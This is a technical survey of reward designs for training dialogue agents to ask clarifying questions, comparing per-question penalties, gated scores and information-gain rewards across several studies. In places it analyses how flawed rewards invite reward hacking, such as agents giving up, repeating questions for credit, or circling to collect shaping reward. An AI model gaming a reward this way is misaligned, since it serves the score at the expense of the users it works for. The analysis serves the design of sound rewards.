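The interaction quality, iq, runs from 1 to 5, so the first term runs from 0 to 20, as before. The estimator was trained on 200 calls to a bus information line, in which three experts had rated the quality at every turn. It doesn't require the caller's goal as an input, so a developer can use it where success is unknown. Its inputs do include whether the agent has just repeated its previous question, so a repeated question can lower the reward more than a new one, because it may reduce iq as well as adding a turn.

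Ultes trained agents with both rewards in five simulated domains, covering restaurants, hotels and laptops. The averages were:

| Rate of simulated speech errors | Success, old reward | Success, new reward | Turns, old reward | Turns, new reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 98% | 98% | 5.76 | 5.47 |
| 15% | 92% | 91% | 7.13 | 6.52 |
| 30% | 83% | 82% | 8.20 | 7.66 |

Task success hardly changed, and sessions became slightly shorter, though most of the differences in length were not significant. Estimated quality rose by a little under 0.2 points at each error rate. This is weak evidence that users were happier, because the same estimator supplied the training reward and no person rated these sessions.

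The replacement also changes the reward for failed sessions. A six-turn session that fails but gets an iq of 4 earns −6 under the old reward and 9 under the new one. This could teach an agent to be pleasant without completing the task, but it also helps an agent that often fails distinguish better failures from worse ones.

That may explain a result in Rojas-Barahona (2021), *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, which tested both rewards on simulated bus enquiries. When the agent had to handle six constraints, such as the origin and the time, the quality reward raised success from 81% to 97% and cut the average length from 11 turns to 8.9. With four constraints, both rewards reached 99%. But this estimator worked from the words of the conversation and transferred badly. An agent trained with it on restaurant enquiries succeeded 44% of the time, against 99% with the plain success reward.

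### The break-even rule

Suppose a success earns S, a failure earns F and each question costs c. If the agent acts now, it succeeds with probability p. If it hears the answer first, it succeeds with probability p′. Asking pays if

p′ × S + (1 − p′) × F − c > p × S + (1 − p) × F

which simplifies to

p′ − p > c / (S − F)

The agent should ask a question only if the answer raises its chance of success by more than the penalty for asking divided by the difference in reward between success and failure. This is the value-of-information rule with the same penalty for every question.

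With a reward of 20 for success and a penalty of 1 per turn, another turn is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 1/20, or 5 percentage points. The threshold is also 5 points if success earns 1, failure earns −1 and each question carries a penalty of 0.1, because the difference between success and failure is 2. If failure earns 0 instead, the same penalty doubles the threshold to 10 points. The size of a penalty is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rewards for success and failure.

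When an agent needs several answers, it should apply the rule to all of them together. In the eight-flight example, the first question alone isn't worth its price of 0.2, but all three together are worth their combined price. A reward for the whole session accounts for this because it compares the total price with the final result.

### Additive and gated charges

A fixed penalty per question can also train an agent to give up on tasks that need many questions. Suppose a task needs twelve questions, and the agent receives 1 for success and loses 0.1 for each question. An agent that asks all twelve and completes the task scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. An agent that gives up at once scores 0, which is higher.

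This could have happened with the older reward too. The 200 calls used for Ultes's estimator contain 4,885 turns, or about 24 per call. A successful call of that length would earn 20 − 24 = −4, while one that failed after a single turn would earn −1. The simulated sessions were short enough to avoid the problem.

A success-gated score avoids it at any length. Instead of subtracting 0.1, the developer multiplies the reward of a successful session by 0.9 for each question and gives every failed session zero:

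| Questions | Additive, success | Additive, failure | Gated, success | Gated, failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 12 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0.28 | 0 |

Completing the twelve-question task now earns 0.28, which is better than failing. The two methods barely differ for short sessions. In the flight example, session A earns 0.7 or 0.73 and session B earns 0.5 or 0.59, depending on the method, while session C averages 0.125 under both.

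The break-even rule is different, however. Under the gate, one more question pays if p′ × 0.9 > p, so the answer has to raise the chance of success by about 11% of its current value:

| Chance of success now | Chance needed after the answer, additive | Chance needed after the answer, gated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 60% | 55.6% |
| 80% | 90% | 88.9% |

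An agent that will probably fail can therefore justify almost any question, which is reasonable if the question might rescue the task. But once a session is certain to fail, the gated score does nothing to discourage further questions, because a failure after the user has answered 30 questions scores the same as a failure after none.

One possible fix is to subtract a small amount from the reward for each question in a failed session, say 0.01 each, up to 0.1 in total. Any success would still score higher than any failure. But in group-relative training, even a small penalty on failures can teach the agent to ask no questions on hard tasks. A hard limit on the number of questions is cruder but doesn't add this incentive.

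### Identifying an object at 0.1 per question

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses an additive charge. It avoids the giving-up problem by scoring a wrong answer −1 instead of 0 and limiting the agent to three questions. The worst successful session therefore earns 0.7, which is more than the agent can earn by giving up.

Their tasks come from shopping dialogues. A customer might ask "How highly rated is that one?" when seven items of clothing fit the conversation. The agent can ask about one attribute at a time, such as the brand or the side of the room the item is on, or it can name an item and end the session. A scripted customer answers truthfully. The average reward depends only on accuracy and the number of questions:

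average reward = 2 × accuracy − 1 − 0.1 × average questions

They compared several ways of training a model with 7 billion parameters. The imitation method copies a program that knows the right item and always asks the question that best splits the remaining candidates. The GRPO agents start from that model and train on the reward. In BACE, the researchers' own method, the imitation model writes one question and one answer at each turn, and a small added component learns from the reward which of the two to send. The results on 2,483 test sessions were:

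| Method | Accuracy | Questions | Reward | Stopped at the right time, two questions needed | Stopped at the right time, three or more needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer at once | 79.2% | 0 | 0.584 | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained model, no instructions | 78.2% | 0.79 | 0.486 | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Ask once, then answer | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation | 99.0% | 0.43 | 0.938 | 89.1% | 66.7% |
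| GRPO | 98.3% | 0.39 | 0.926 | 70.2% | 35.0% |
| BACE | 99.2% | 0.43 | 0.940 | 85.3% | 83.3% |

The first three rows follow the break-even rule. Asking once in every session raised accuracy by 10 points, twice the threshold, and therefore raised the reward. The untrained model's questions didn't improve accuracy, so they lowered its reward. Many of them were offers to add something to the basket, and most weren't really clarifying questions.

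The GRPO agents learned to ask too few questions. They usually erred by stopping one question early and guessing between two items. Such a guess earns 0 on average, while asking a question that separates the items earns 1 minus a penalty of 0.1, so the penalty doesn't justify stopping. Much of the problem came from one of the five GRPO runs, which stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training sessions. Long sessions were also rare in training, with only 162 of 11,082 needing exactly three questions.

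BACE learned from the same reward without this problem. More than 99% of its decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one candidate remained. But it only slightly outperformed the imitation model, which was trained without the per-question penalty. A developer who already has the right decision for every step therefore gains little by adding the penalty here.

The experiment also can't establish that a charge removes waste. Only 1.3% of the imitation model's questions repeated something already known, so there was almost no waste to remove. The charge didn't remove it, and the share was higher after GRPO (2.8%) and with BACE (3.7%). The test was also easy in one respect, because the agent could see the list of candidates, which had only one item when the request was clear.

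### Different prices for different kinds of question

A single price may be too crude when some questions ask for much more help than others. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, set four prices for a simulated robot that has to find a particular object, such as one laptop among several. It can ask an all-knowing helper about the object's appearance, the room, the route, or whether the object in front of it is the right one. The score is success-gated:

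score = success × e^(−sum of the weights of all questions asked)

| Question about | Weight | Reduction in the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance | 0.182 | 17% |
| Room or region | 0.162 | 15% |
| Direction or route | 0.240 | 21% |
| Confirmation | 0.103 | 10% |

The robot is penalized again if it repeats a question. To set the weights, Zhao and colleagues had a language model rate how useful each kind of clue was in existing navigation instructions and dialogues written by people. More useful clues carry larger penalties.

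This makes sense when the purpose is to measure how well a robot finds its own way. It works poorly for a developer who wants to spare the user trouble, because it penalizes a question most heavily when it settles the task and only lightly when it achieves little. For that developer, the penalty should depend on how much trouble the question is to answer.

No agent trained on this score. Instead, the robot's language model saw the relative prices, its remaining question budget and the facts it had already learned. Zhao and colleagues compared four existing agents with and without this information on 500 tasks:

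| Agent | Questions, before | Questions, after | Success, before | Success, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTA | 8.25 | 3.44 | 26.7% | 26.0% |
| MapGPT | 8.87 | 3.28 | 15.9% | 16.5% |
| NavGPT | 9.02 | 3.21 | 14.8% | 14.3% |
| COIN | 9.06 | 2.61 | 18.6% | 13.0% |

Three agents asked about 60% fewer questions with almost no loss of success, so most of the questions they dropped had been useless to them. COIN's success fell by 5.6 points when it went from 3.58 route questions per task to none, which suggests that some of those questions had helped. The agents saw a budget as well as prices, so the comparison doesn't show how much the prices contributed.

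The researchers' own agent, TANDEM, succeeded on 35.3% of tasks with an average of 3.57 questions, and on 20.0% when it couldn't ask any. Its weighted score without questions should also be 20.0, because there are no questions to reduce it, but the paper lists 14.2. Some of the weighted scores must have been calculated differently or contain errors, so the success rates and question counts are safer to rely on.

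Zhao and colleagues argue that a uniform price would be unfair to hard tasks. TANDEM asked 2.32 questions on easy tasks and 5.33 on hard ones, mainly because it had more similar objects to check. Confirmation questions rose from 0.05 to 2.60 per task. The extra confirmation questions lower the score by 23% at the weight set for that type, and would lower it by 35% at the average of the four weights. Separate prices therefore reduce the disadvantage of hard tasks but don't remove it.

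### A bonus paid only for correct answers

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, turned the charge into a shrinking bonus. A correct answer earns a base reward, and the agent can earn up to the same amount again for how it asked:

reward = base × correct × (1 + asked × E × H)

E = (N − n) / (N − 1)

Here "correct" and "asked" are each 1 or 0, n is the number of turns in which the agent asked something, and N is the maximum, which was five in the tests. H is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how helpful the questions were. A wrong answer earns nothing. If H and the base are both 1, a correct answer earns 2 after one question, 1.75 after two and 1.5 after three.

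A correct answer without any question earns a reward of only 1. Chen and colleagues write that the design rewards direct answers to clear requests, but the formula gives a higher reward for asking one question than for asking none, unless the judge considers the question completely unhelpful. The penalty applies only once the agent asks a second question.

A test on requests with known ambiguity fits this reading. The trained model asked about 49.5% of the ambiguous requests and 29.5% of the clear ones, while GPT-4o asked about 15.4% and 4.4%. Overall, the trained model was right about whether to ask 60.0% of the time, compared with 55.5% for GPT-4o. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common ambiguous requests are. If only one request in ten were ambiguous, GPT-4o would make the right choice much more often.

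The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and a simulated user who starts with a vague request:

| Task and measure | Before reinforcement learning | After | After, with no user to consult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 9.7% | 32.7% | 20.8% |
| Programming, pass rate | 9.1% | 22.9% | 10.9% |
| Editing, similarity to the target text | 24.75 | 41.36 | 41.05 |

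In mathematics and programming, the agent did much better when it could ask the user. In editing, it did almost as well without asking, so the questions can't explain its gain there. Its turns per session fell from 2.00 to 1.00 in editing but increased in the other two tasks.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the reward in the mathematics task. With no bonus, accuracy was 27.5% with 2.04 turns. A bonus for efficiency alone produced the fewest turns but lowered accuracy to 25.1%, because the agent answered before it had enough information. A bonus for helpfulness alone produced the most turns, 2.63. The full reward gave 32.7% accuracy with 1.80 turns. Counting questions was useful here only when combined with a judgment of whether they helped.

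Eight people then compared the agent with two untrained models on math problems with a missing fact. They preferred the agent to the reasoning model it started from in 52% of comparisons and preferred the original in 20%. Against an ordinary model, the figures were 35% and 22%. The participants belonged to the research group, and neither comparison model had been trained on a success-only reward, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

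### Charging for length

Some developers charge for text instead of questions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a conversation as

reward = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

where λ is the price per token and a language model gives a score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement. The charge counts what the user reads and writes, so one long, rambling question costs more than two short ones. It can't exceed 1, and any text beyond that point is free.

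The agent doesn't have to succeed to earn a reward, so a failed conversation can earn more than a successful one. For example, a failed conversation with a charge of 0.2 and a judge's score of 0.9 earns 0.7, while a successful one with the full charge and a judge's score of 0.3 earns 0.3.

In simulated mathematics sessions, the best version raised accuracy from 11.0% to 16.5% and reduced the agent's text from 3,400 tokens to 2,370. In a study with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. These results are for the whole method, which also estimates how each reply will affect later turns, so they don't isolate the effect of the length penalty.

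### Setting the price

The break-even rule turns the choice of a price into a question about users. A threshold of 5 points means that 20 people each answer one more question to prevent one failure. That may be too little asking for a ticket the airline won't refund, and too much for a booking the user can change for free. Once a developer has chosen an acceptable number of extra answers per prevented failure, the additive price is

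price = (reward for success − reward for failure) / extra answers per prevented failure

If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the developer would accept 20 extra answers, the price is 0.05.

The next check is whether the price is low enough for the longest legitimate task. Under an additive charge, finishing that task must earn more than giving up, so the price per question must be less than the difference between the rewards for success and failure, divided by the number of questions the task needs. For the twelve-question task, the limit is 1/12, or about 0.083. If users would choose a higher price, the developer can use a gate, or charge only for questions beyond a reference count, as RideWay does.

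Human judgments can replace some of the guesswork in setting penalties. RideWay's fitted penalties cover only successful sessions, but PARADISE's regression can include failed ones, so it directly estimates how many questions count as much as one failure. In the invented train example, an increase of one standard deviation in repairs cancels an increase of almost two standard deviations in success. Such estimates can still mislead, because a difficult task may cause long dialogues, failures and low ratings together. Walker and colleagues warn against applying a fitted formula to other agents or tasks without further tests.

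However developers choose the price, they should try several values and record both task success and the number of questions asked, especially because group-relative training can cancel the price's effect.

### A needed question costs as much as a wasted one

The main objection to a fixed penalty per question is that it is the same for good and bad questions. Suppose that in session D the agent asks for the flight's date, the time of day, and the date again, then guesses between the nonstop and the one-stop flight. It has asked three questions, as in session A, so it loses the same 0.3. If the guess is right, both sessions score 0.7.

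Defenders of a flat price can reply that the success term already separates needed questions from repeated ones. The agent in session D guesses wrong half the time, so it averages 0.2, while the agent in session A always earns 0.7. Over many sessions, needed questions raise the success reward by more than their price and repeated ones don't, so the developer never has to decide which is which. This is an advantage because judges make mistakes and lists of needed facts are expensive to prepare.

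The reply assumes that the agent can learn from those averages, but the experiments give reasons to doubt this. A fixed price rewards an agent both for asking fewer questions and for asking better ones, and asking fewer is easier to learn. GRPO credits a redundant question as much as a useful one in the same dialogue, and the GRPO agents that Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained sometimes dropped a question worth ten times its price. In Chen and colleagues' mathematics task, an agent rewarded only for efficiency was less accurate than one rewarded only for success.

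The reply also fails when the success measure misses part of what the user wants. In 1997, Walker and colleagues gave the example of an agent that suggests an express train instead of a local one. Finding the better train may take a longer conversation, but both trains count equally as success, so the extra questions only lower the score. The same problem arises in tasks such as writing, where longer sessions are sometimes associated with better work.

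Setting penalties by question type, as Zhao and colleagues do, doesn't solve this either. Their penalty for asking whether an object is the right one is 0.103, both when the robot has just found a new laptop and when it asks about the same laptop a second time.

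## Scoring each question by what its answer adds

A turn-level reward scores each question separately, so training can discourage a repeated question in a successful session and still encourage the useful questions around it. In ordinary GRPO, all five of session B's questions share one advantage. The turn-level version applies the same formula to each turn separately, comparing the turn's reward with the rewards for the same turn in the other runs.

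*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) proves that you can't tell how good each question was from a session's total reward if good and bad questions can occur in sessions with the same total. For example, if an agent succeeds after five questions and two were wasted, the total is the same whichever two they were.

Choosing the score is the hard part. The simplest designs check each question against a list of missing facts. Others measure how much closer the reply brought a model's estimates to the truth.

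### Fixed scores for asking about a missing fact

*When and What to Ask* introduces AskBench, which turns exam questions into conversations by removing facts. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain. The agent sees only "a patient" with chest pain, and a hidden list records what is missing. During training, a second language model plays the user and marks which listed facts each message asks about. Before the last turn, the rewards are:

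| What the agent does | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Gives its final answer | −2.0 |
| Asks about none of the listed facts | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |

On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and another question −2.

An early answer therefore loses as many points as two and a half pointless questions. Suppose the −2.0 applied only when a fact was still missing, and the agent estimated the chance of that as u. The expected penalties would be equal when 2.0 × u = 0.8 × (1 − u), which gives u = 29%. The agent would ask whenever u was higher, which seems reasonable for a medical diagnosis.

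As written, however, the formula penalizes every answer before the last turn, even if the agent has all the facts. A pointless question scores 1.2 higher than answering, so the agent should always ask until the last turn. The formula also doesn't remove a fact from the list once the user has supplied it. In a three-turn conversation, an agent that asks for everything, asks for everything again and then answers correctly earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the highest possible total. The judge might not count the repeated request, but the formula doesn't require this.

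The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 400 conversations with missing facts. Accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, and the share of answers given after the agent had obtained every missing fact rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. With only an instruction to ask first, accuracy was 49.1% and the share was 50.3%. Some of the accuracy gain is probably unrelated to asking, because the same training raised accuracy on medical questions with no missing facts from 65.3% to 93.6%.

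Unnecessary questions also became more common. In the conversations with missing facts, the share in which the agent kept asking after it had all the facts rose only from 0.3% to 3.0%. But a second agent, trained to correct users' false claims, did this in 46.3% of conversations containing such claims, up from 0.8% for the untrained model. On another benchmark, the first agent answered 62.5% of clear requests directly, down from 100%. All the published rates for clear requests are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight such requests. The formula encourages more asking, but the researchers didn't test other values for the scores, so they haven't shown that it caused the increase.

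### A penalty that grows with each repeat

Some agents spend half an hour browsing the web before they write a report, so a misunderstanding at the start is expensive. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to question the user before such an agent begins. Each question earns

reward = 2 × match + format, if it triggers no penalty

reward = −2 × penalty + format, if it does

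The match, which is at most 1, measures how similar the question is to the closest of the user's hidden preferences. An embedding model calculates it by turning sentences into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. The format score is 1 for a message with one question, 0.5 for two and 0 for more. The penalty for a repeat is

penalty = 2 × (number of earlier repeats + 1)

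A perfect new question therefore scores 3, the first repeat −3, the second −7 and the third −11. Session B's three useful questions would score up to 9 in total, and its two repeats would score −10.

This growth doesn't always affect training, because GRPO can cancel the size of a penalty, as it does with a fixed charge. Luo and colleagues compare several questions that could follow the same conversation. If two are equally good and the other two are repeats, the advantages are the same whether a repeat scores −3 or −7. A bigger penalty matters only when the questions also differ in other ways, and then it shrinks the gap in advantage between good and mediocre questions.

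Luo and colleagues expanded 50 research tasks into 2,347 turns of model-written dialogue for the first stage of training. The second stage added sessions with a simulated user, along with the penalties. They tested the agent on 50 other tasks, with nine questions per session:

| Training | Questions that matched a hidden preference | Hidden preferences found | Score of the final report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
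| Both stages | 36.4% | 27.5% | 43.65 |
| Both stages, no penalties | 12.7% | 15.8% | 41.96 |
| First stage only | 22.9% | 20.3% | 42.89 |
| No questions to the user | none | none | 39.39 |

(The paper's text swaps the definitions of the first two measures, but its other results fit the labels used here.)

Without penalties, adding the simulated sessions made the agent worse, possibly because a repeated question still resembles a hidden preference and so earns a good match score. Every session has a fixed number of questions, so the agent doesn't learn when to stop.

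### Rewarding movement toward the true goal

A list of missing facts is expensive to prepare. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* needs only a statement of what the user wants, which every τ-bench task already has. The reward for a question is

reward = [log P(goal after the question and reply) − log P(goal before them)] / length of the goal

Here P is the probability that a language model assigns to the text of the user's goal. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable, and 0 if the agent asks nothing. The average of the difference in brackets over the possible replies equals the information gain if the model's probabilities are accurate.

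The researchers trained a separate question-writing model with 1.7 billion parameters, which can step in after the main agent uses a tool. They left the main agent unchanged and used 2,676 points from shop sessions as training data. The results on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with users who gave vague instructions, were:

| Question-writing model | Shop success | Airline success | Questions per task |
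| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the probability after the reply only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the change in probability | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the agent sees the full instruction | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0 |

The improvement over no questions is about two shop tasks and one or two airline tasks, so it could be due to chance. The fall from 4.2 questions to 1.3 is much clearer. Results from four other main agents also give some support for the improvement, since their average success rose by 1.5 to 6.4 points when they used the trained question writer.

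The fourth row is hard to explain. All the questions in a group follow the same conversation, so they share the same probability before the question, and subtracting it shouldn't change their advantages. The difference must have another cause, such as chance or the way the program scored asking nothing.

### Why the gains add up to the same total

Information gain has a more basic limitation as a reward. Let H₀ be the uncertainty at the start of a session and Hₜ the uncertainty after question t. If each question earns the fall in uncertainty it brings, n questions earn

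(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ

In this telescoping sum, every middle term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total depends only on the uncertainty at the start and the end, however many questions the agent asked.

| Session | Gain from each question, in bits | Total | Total with a charge of 0.1 per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.7 |
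| B | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 2.5 |

Without the charge, A and B are tied again, just as they were under a success-only reward.

Scoring each turn separately solves part of the problem. While there is still something to learn, a repeated question earns 0 and a useful one earns 1, so the repeat gets a negative advantage. Once the agent knows the flight, asking another question and asking nothing both earn 0, so all the advantages are zero and training doesn't push the agent to stop. Comparing whole sessions turn by turn doesn't help either. Nath and colleagues compare only the runs that are still going at each turn, so a run like session A, which ends after three questions, is no longer in the comparison when session B starts repeating questions.

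Some measures of progress don't telescope. Nath and colleagues reward the fraction of remaining candidates that an answer rules out. Two questions that each halve the list earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while a single question that cuts it to a quarter earns 0.75. This reward favours splitting one good question into two, although Nath and colleagues also penalize repetition and give a bonus for finishing efficiently.

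### Counting facts or measuring uncertainty

Information gain is still useful despite the telescoping problem, because an agent also has to learn which facts are worth asking for. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* with Nous, an agent that asks what a user wants in a scientific diagram. They used 1,000 published diagrams to estimate how common each layout, colour scheme and other attribute was. When an answer settles an attribute, the agent receives a reward equal to that attribute's entropy. Learning the layout earns it 3 bits if eight layouts are equally common, while learning the background earns it only 0.47 bits if 90% of diagrams have a white background and the rest are grey.

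They then trained a second version that earned one point for every attribute settled:

| Reward | Turns | Information gained | Comparisons won, human judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in entropy | 20.3 | 120.5 bits | 68% |
| Number of attributes settled | 13.6 | 97.1 bits | 28% |

The counting agent had shorter dialogues, but people usually preferred other agents' diagrams. Sun and colleagues think the counting agent asked broad questions that settled many unimportant attributes. The entropy agent also gained information faster, reaching 99.1 bits after ten turns. This measure favours the entropy agent because it was trained on information gained, but the human judgments don't have this problem.

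The entropy agent's next ten turns added only 21.4 bits. Users differ in whether they would answer ten more questions for a better diagram, but the reward can't reflect this because it doesn't penalize additional turns.

### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers have known since the 1990s that rewarding progress can backfire. In one well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward for moving toward its goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced faults of this kind to the form of the extra reward and found a form that avoids them:

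extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The potential, Φ, is any score for how promising a situation is, and γ is the discount for delay. The best policy, meaning the way of acting that earns the most on average, stays the same when this reward is added, because of the same cancellation as before. *PhysEDA* (2026) proves this for a session of T steps, where everything cancels except γ^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a loop can still earn a positive reward, but going around it can't raise the total. According to *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the potential can also depend on everything that has happened so far, which matters in dialogue because the agent's uncertainty depends on the whole conversation.

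If γ is 1 and the potential is minus the uncertainty, the extra reward is exactly the information gain. This reward changes the best policy, in favour of learning more than the task requires. When sessions have an end, the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged also requires the potential to be zero at every ending, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. Uncertainty doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that books after two questions still has 1 bit of uncertainty. A third question removes that uncertainty, so it earns an extra bit on top of its effect on the booking. The seat question also earns a bit, although the agent can't use the answer.

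A developer could restore the guarantee by adding the remaining uncertainty to the reward when the session ends. Sessions A, B and C would then all earn 3 bits, even though the agent in session C asks nothing and gets all 3 bits at the end. The extra reward could still help the agent learn faster, but it would give no reason to prefer A to B.

Any reward that deters waste therefore cannot keep the guarantee. A and B are equally good under a success-only reward, so a reward that favours A must change what counts as the best policy. A penalty per question is meant to make this change. Other added rewards can make it unintentionally, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus at every step can favour longer sessions. AskBench's reward of up to 1.0 for each question about a listed fact is a bonus of this kind.

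Setting negative rewards to zero can also create an unintended incentive. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Twenty Questions and rewarded rises in the probability they gave to the secret word, without penalizing falls. Suppose that probability goes from 1/8 to 1/4, back to 1/8 and up to 1/4 again. The changes are +1, −1 and +1 bits, for a total of 1. Ignoring the fall raises the total to 2, so the agent gets more reward if the probability falls and recovers than if it rises once and stays there. Auzina and colleagues found that training was more stable when falls were ignored, and they added penalties for repeated questions and for every turn.

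They compared this agent with one trained by ordinary GRPO, also with a penalty for each turn. The turn-level agent stopped repeating itself sooner, and at the larger of two model sizes it won 33.7% of games, while the GRPO agent won 24.4%. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but the agents differed in both the belief reward and the turn-level scoring, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

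### A bonus for recognizing ambiguous requests

Information gain can't teach an agent to ask if it never tries. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, address this with CIGAsk, which has one reward for what the agent asks and another for whether it asks at all. The total is

reward = answer score + 0.3 × (sum of the gains from its questions) + bonus

The gain compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

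gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, with the reply deleted)

Li and colleagues call this counterfactual information gain. The question stays in the conversation in both cases, so only the reply earns credit. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, supplies the probabilities. The program limits each gain to between −0.5 and 2.0. The bonus depends on a label that says whether the request was ambiguous:

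| | Agent asks at least once | Agent never asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous request | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear request | −0.30 | 0 |

In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", got no new information and gave a wrong figure. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and got the answer right.

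Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o as the simulated user, and normalized the gains separately from the other rewards. On 1,952 questions about financial tables and text, the results were:

| Reward | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer score, gain and bonus | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
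| Without the gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Answer score only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus made the agent ask far more often. The gain improved the answers, but it also made the agent ask about 26.0% of clear requests, up from 16.7%. This may be because a reply can raise the probability of the correct answer even when the agent didn't need it. Before normalization, any gain above 1 outweighs the 0.30 penalty for asking about a clear request.

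Only 16% of the training requests are ambiguous. If the test set is similar, about six in ten of the sessions in which the agent asked a question began with a clear request. Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

The bonus is the same whether the agent asks one question or three, so it doesn't deter a second, unnecessary question. When Li and colleagues trained the agent on a different dataset with longer conversations, they added a penalty of 0.03 per turn to keep training stable.

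### Looking ahead and charging for no progress

A question that brings in one fact may be better than one that brings in two if it leads to a better final answer. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, account for this with a method called DialogGRPO. They started with 4,930 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and removed details to make them vague. For each training request, they then built a map of possible conversations. Each point on the map is a set of facts the agent has obtained so far, and several possible questions lead from it.

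For a question that obtains something new, the reward is

reward = average over possible continuations of (quality of the final answer − λ × turns) + α × (number of new facts, up to a cap)

The first part is the lookahead. The cap stops one very productive question from dominating the comparison. A question that obtains nothing new earns

reward = average lookahead at that point − λ

A repeated question leaves the agent where it was before, with one more turn used. For example, if the penalty λ for a repeated question is 0.05 and the bonus α for each fact obtained is 0.1, two useful questions that each obtain one fact and have lookaheads of 0.80 and 0.70 receive rewards of 0.90 and 0.80. A repeated question receives 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. The advantages of the three questions are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, respectively.

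Unusually, DialogGRPO trains the model to copy every question on the map, weighting each by e^(advantage/β), where β is a constant. If β is 1, the three questions have weights of 3.4, 1 and 0.3, so the model still learns to copy the repeated question, though less than a tenth as strongly as the best one. The map ends once the agent has all the facts, so the penalty covers waste before that point but not later repeats like session B's.

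Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters and tested it on 250 requests in complete and vague versions. For the vaguest version, which keeps little more than the topic, the results were:

| Method | Asked about vague requests | Facts obtained per question | Asked about complete requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.0% | 0.37 | 1.6% |
| Instruction to ask | 47.2% | 0.38 | 42.8% |
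| Copying the best conversations on the map | 85.6% | 0.80 | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 0.87 | 5.2% |

The trained agent asks mainly when something is missing. AskBench's and CIGAsk's rewards did not achieve this as well on their own tests. Zhang and colleagues credit the comparison between questions for the agent's low rate of asking on complete requests. But copying the best conversations alone gave a rate of 6.4%, so most of the effect probably comes from the training data.

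They also removed parts of the reward. Without the lookahead, the final answer's coverage of what the user wanted fell from 0.67 to 0.60. Without the reward for new facts, the agent obtained slightly fewer facts per question. They didn't remove λ by itself, so it's unclear how much the penalty contributed.

### How each design changes the best policy

All five designs change the best policy, though only some of them discourage wasted questions:

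| Design | What the reward favours | Effect of a question that adds nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AskBench | Asking until the last turn | −0.8, but a repeat about a listed fact may earn up to 1.0 |
| IntentRL | New questions close to the user's preferences | A growing penalty for repeats |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* | Anything that makes the true goal more probable | About 0, the same as not asking |
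| CIGAsk | Asking at least once if the request is ambiguous | About 0 after the first question |
| DialogGRPO | Good final answers in few turns | λ below the average lookahead |

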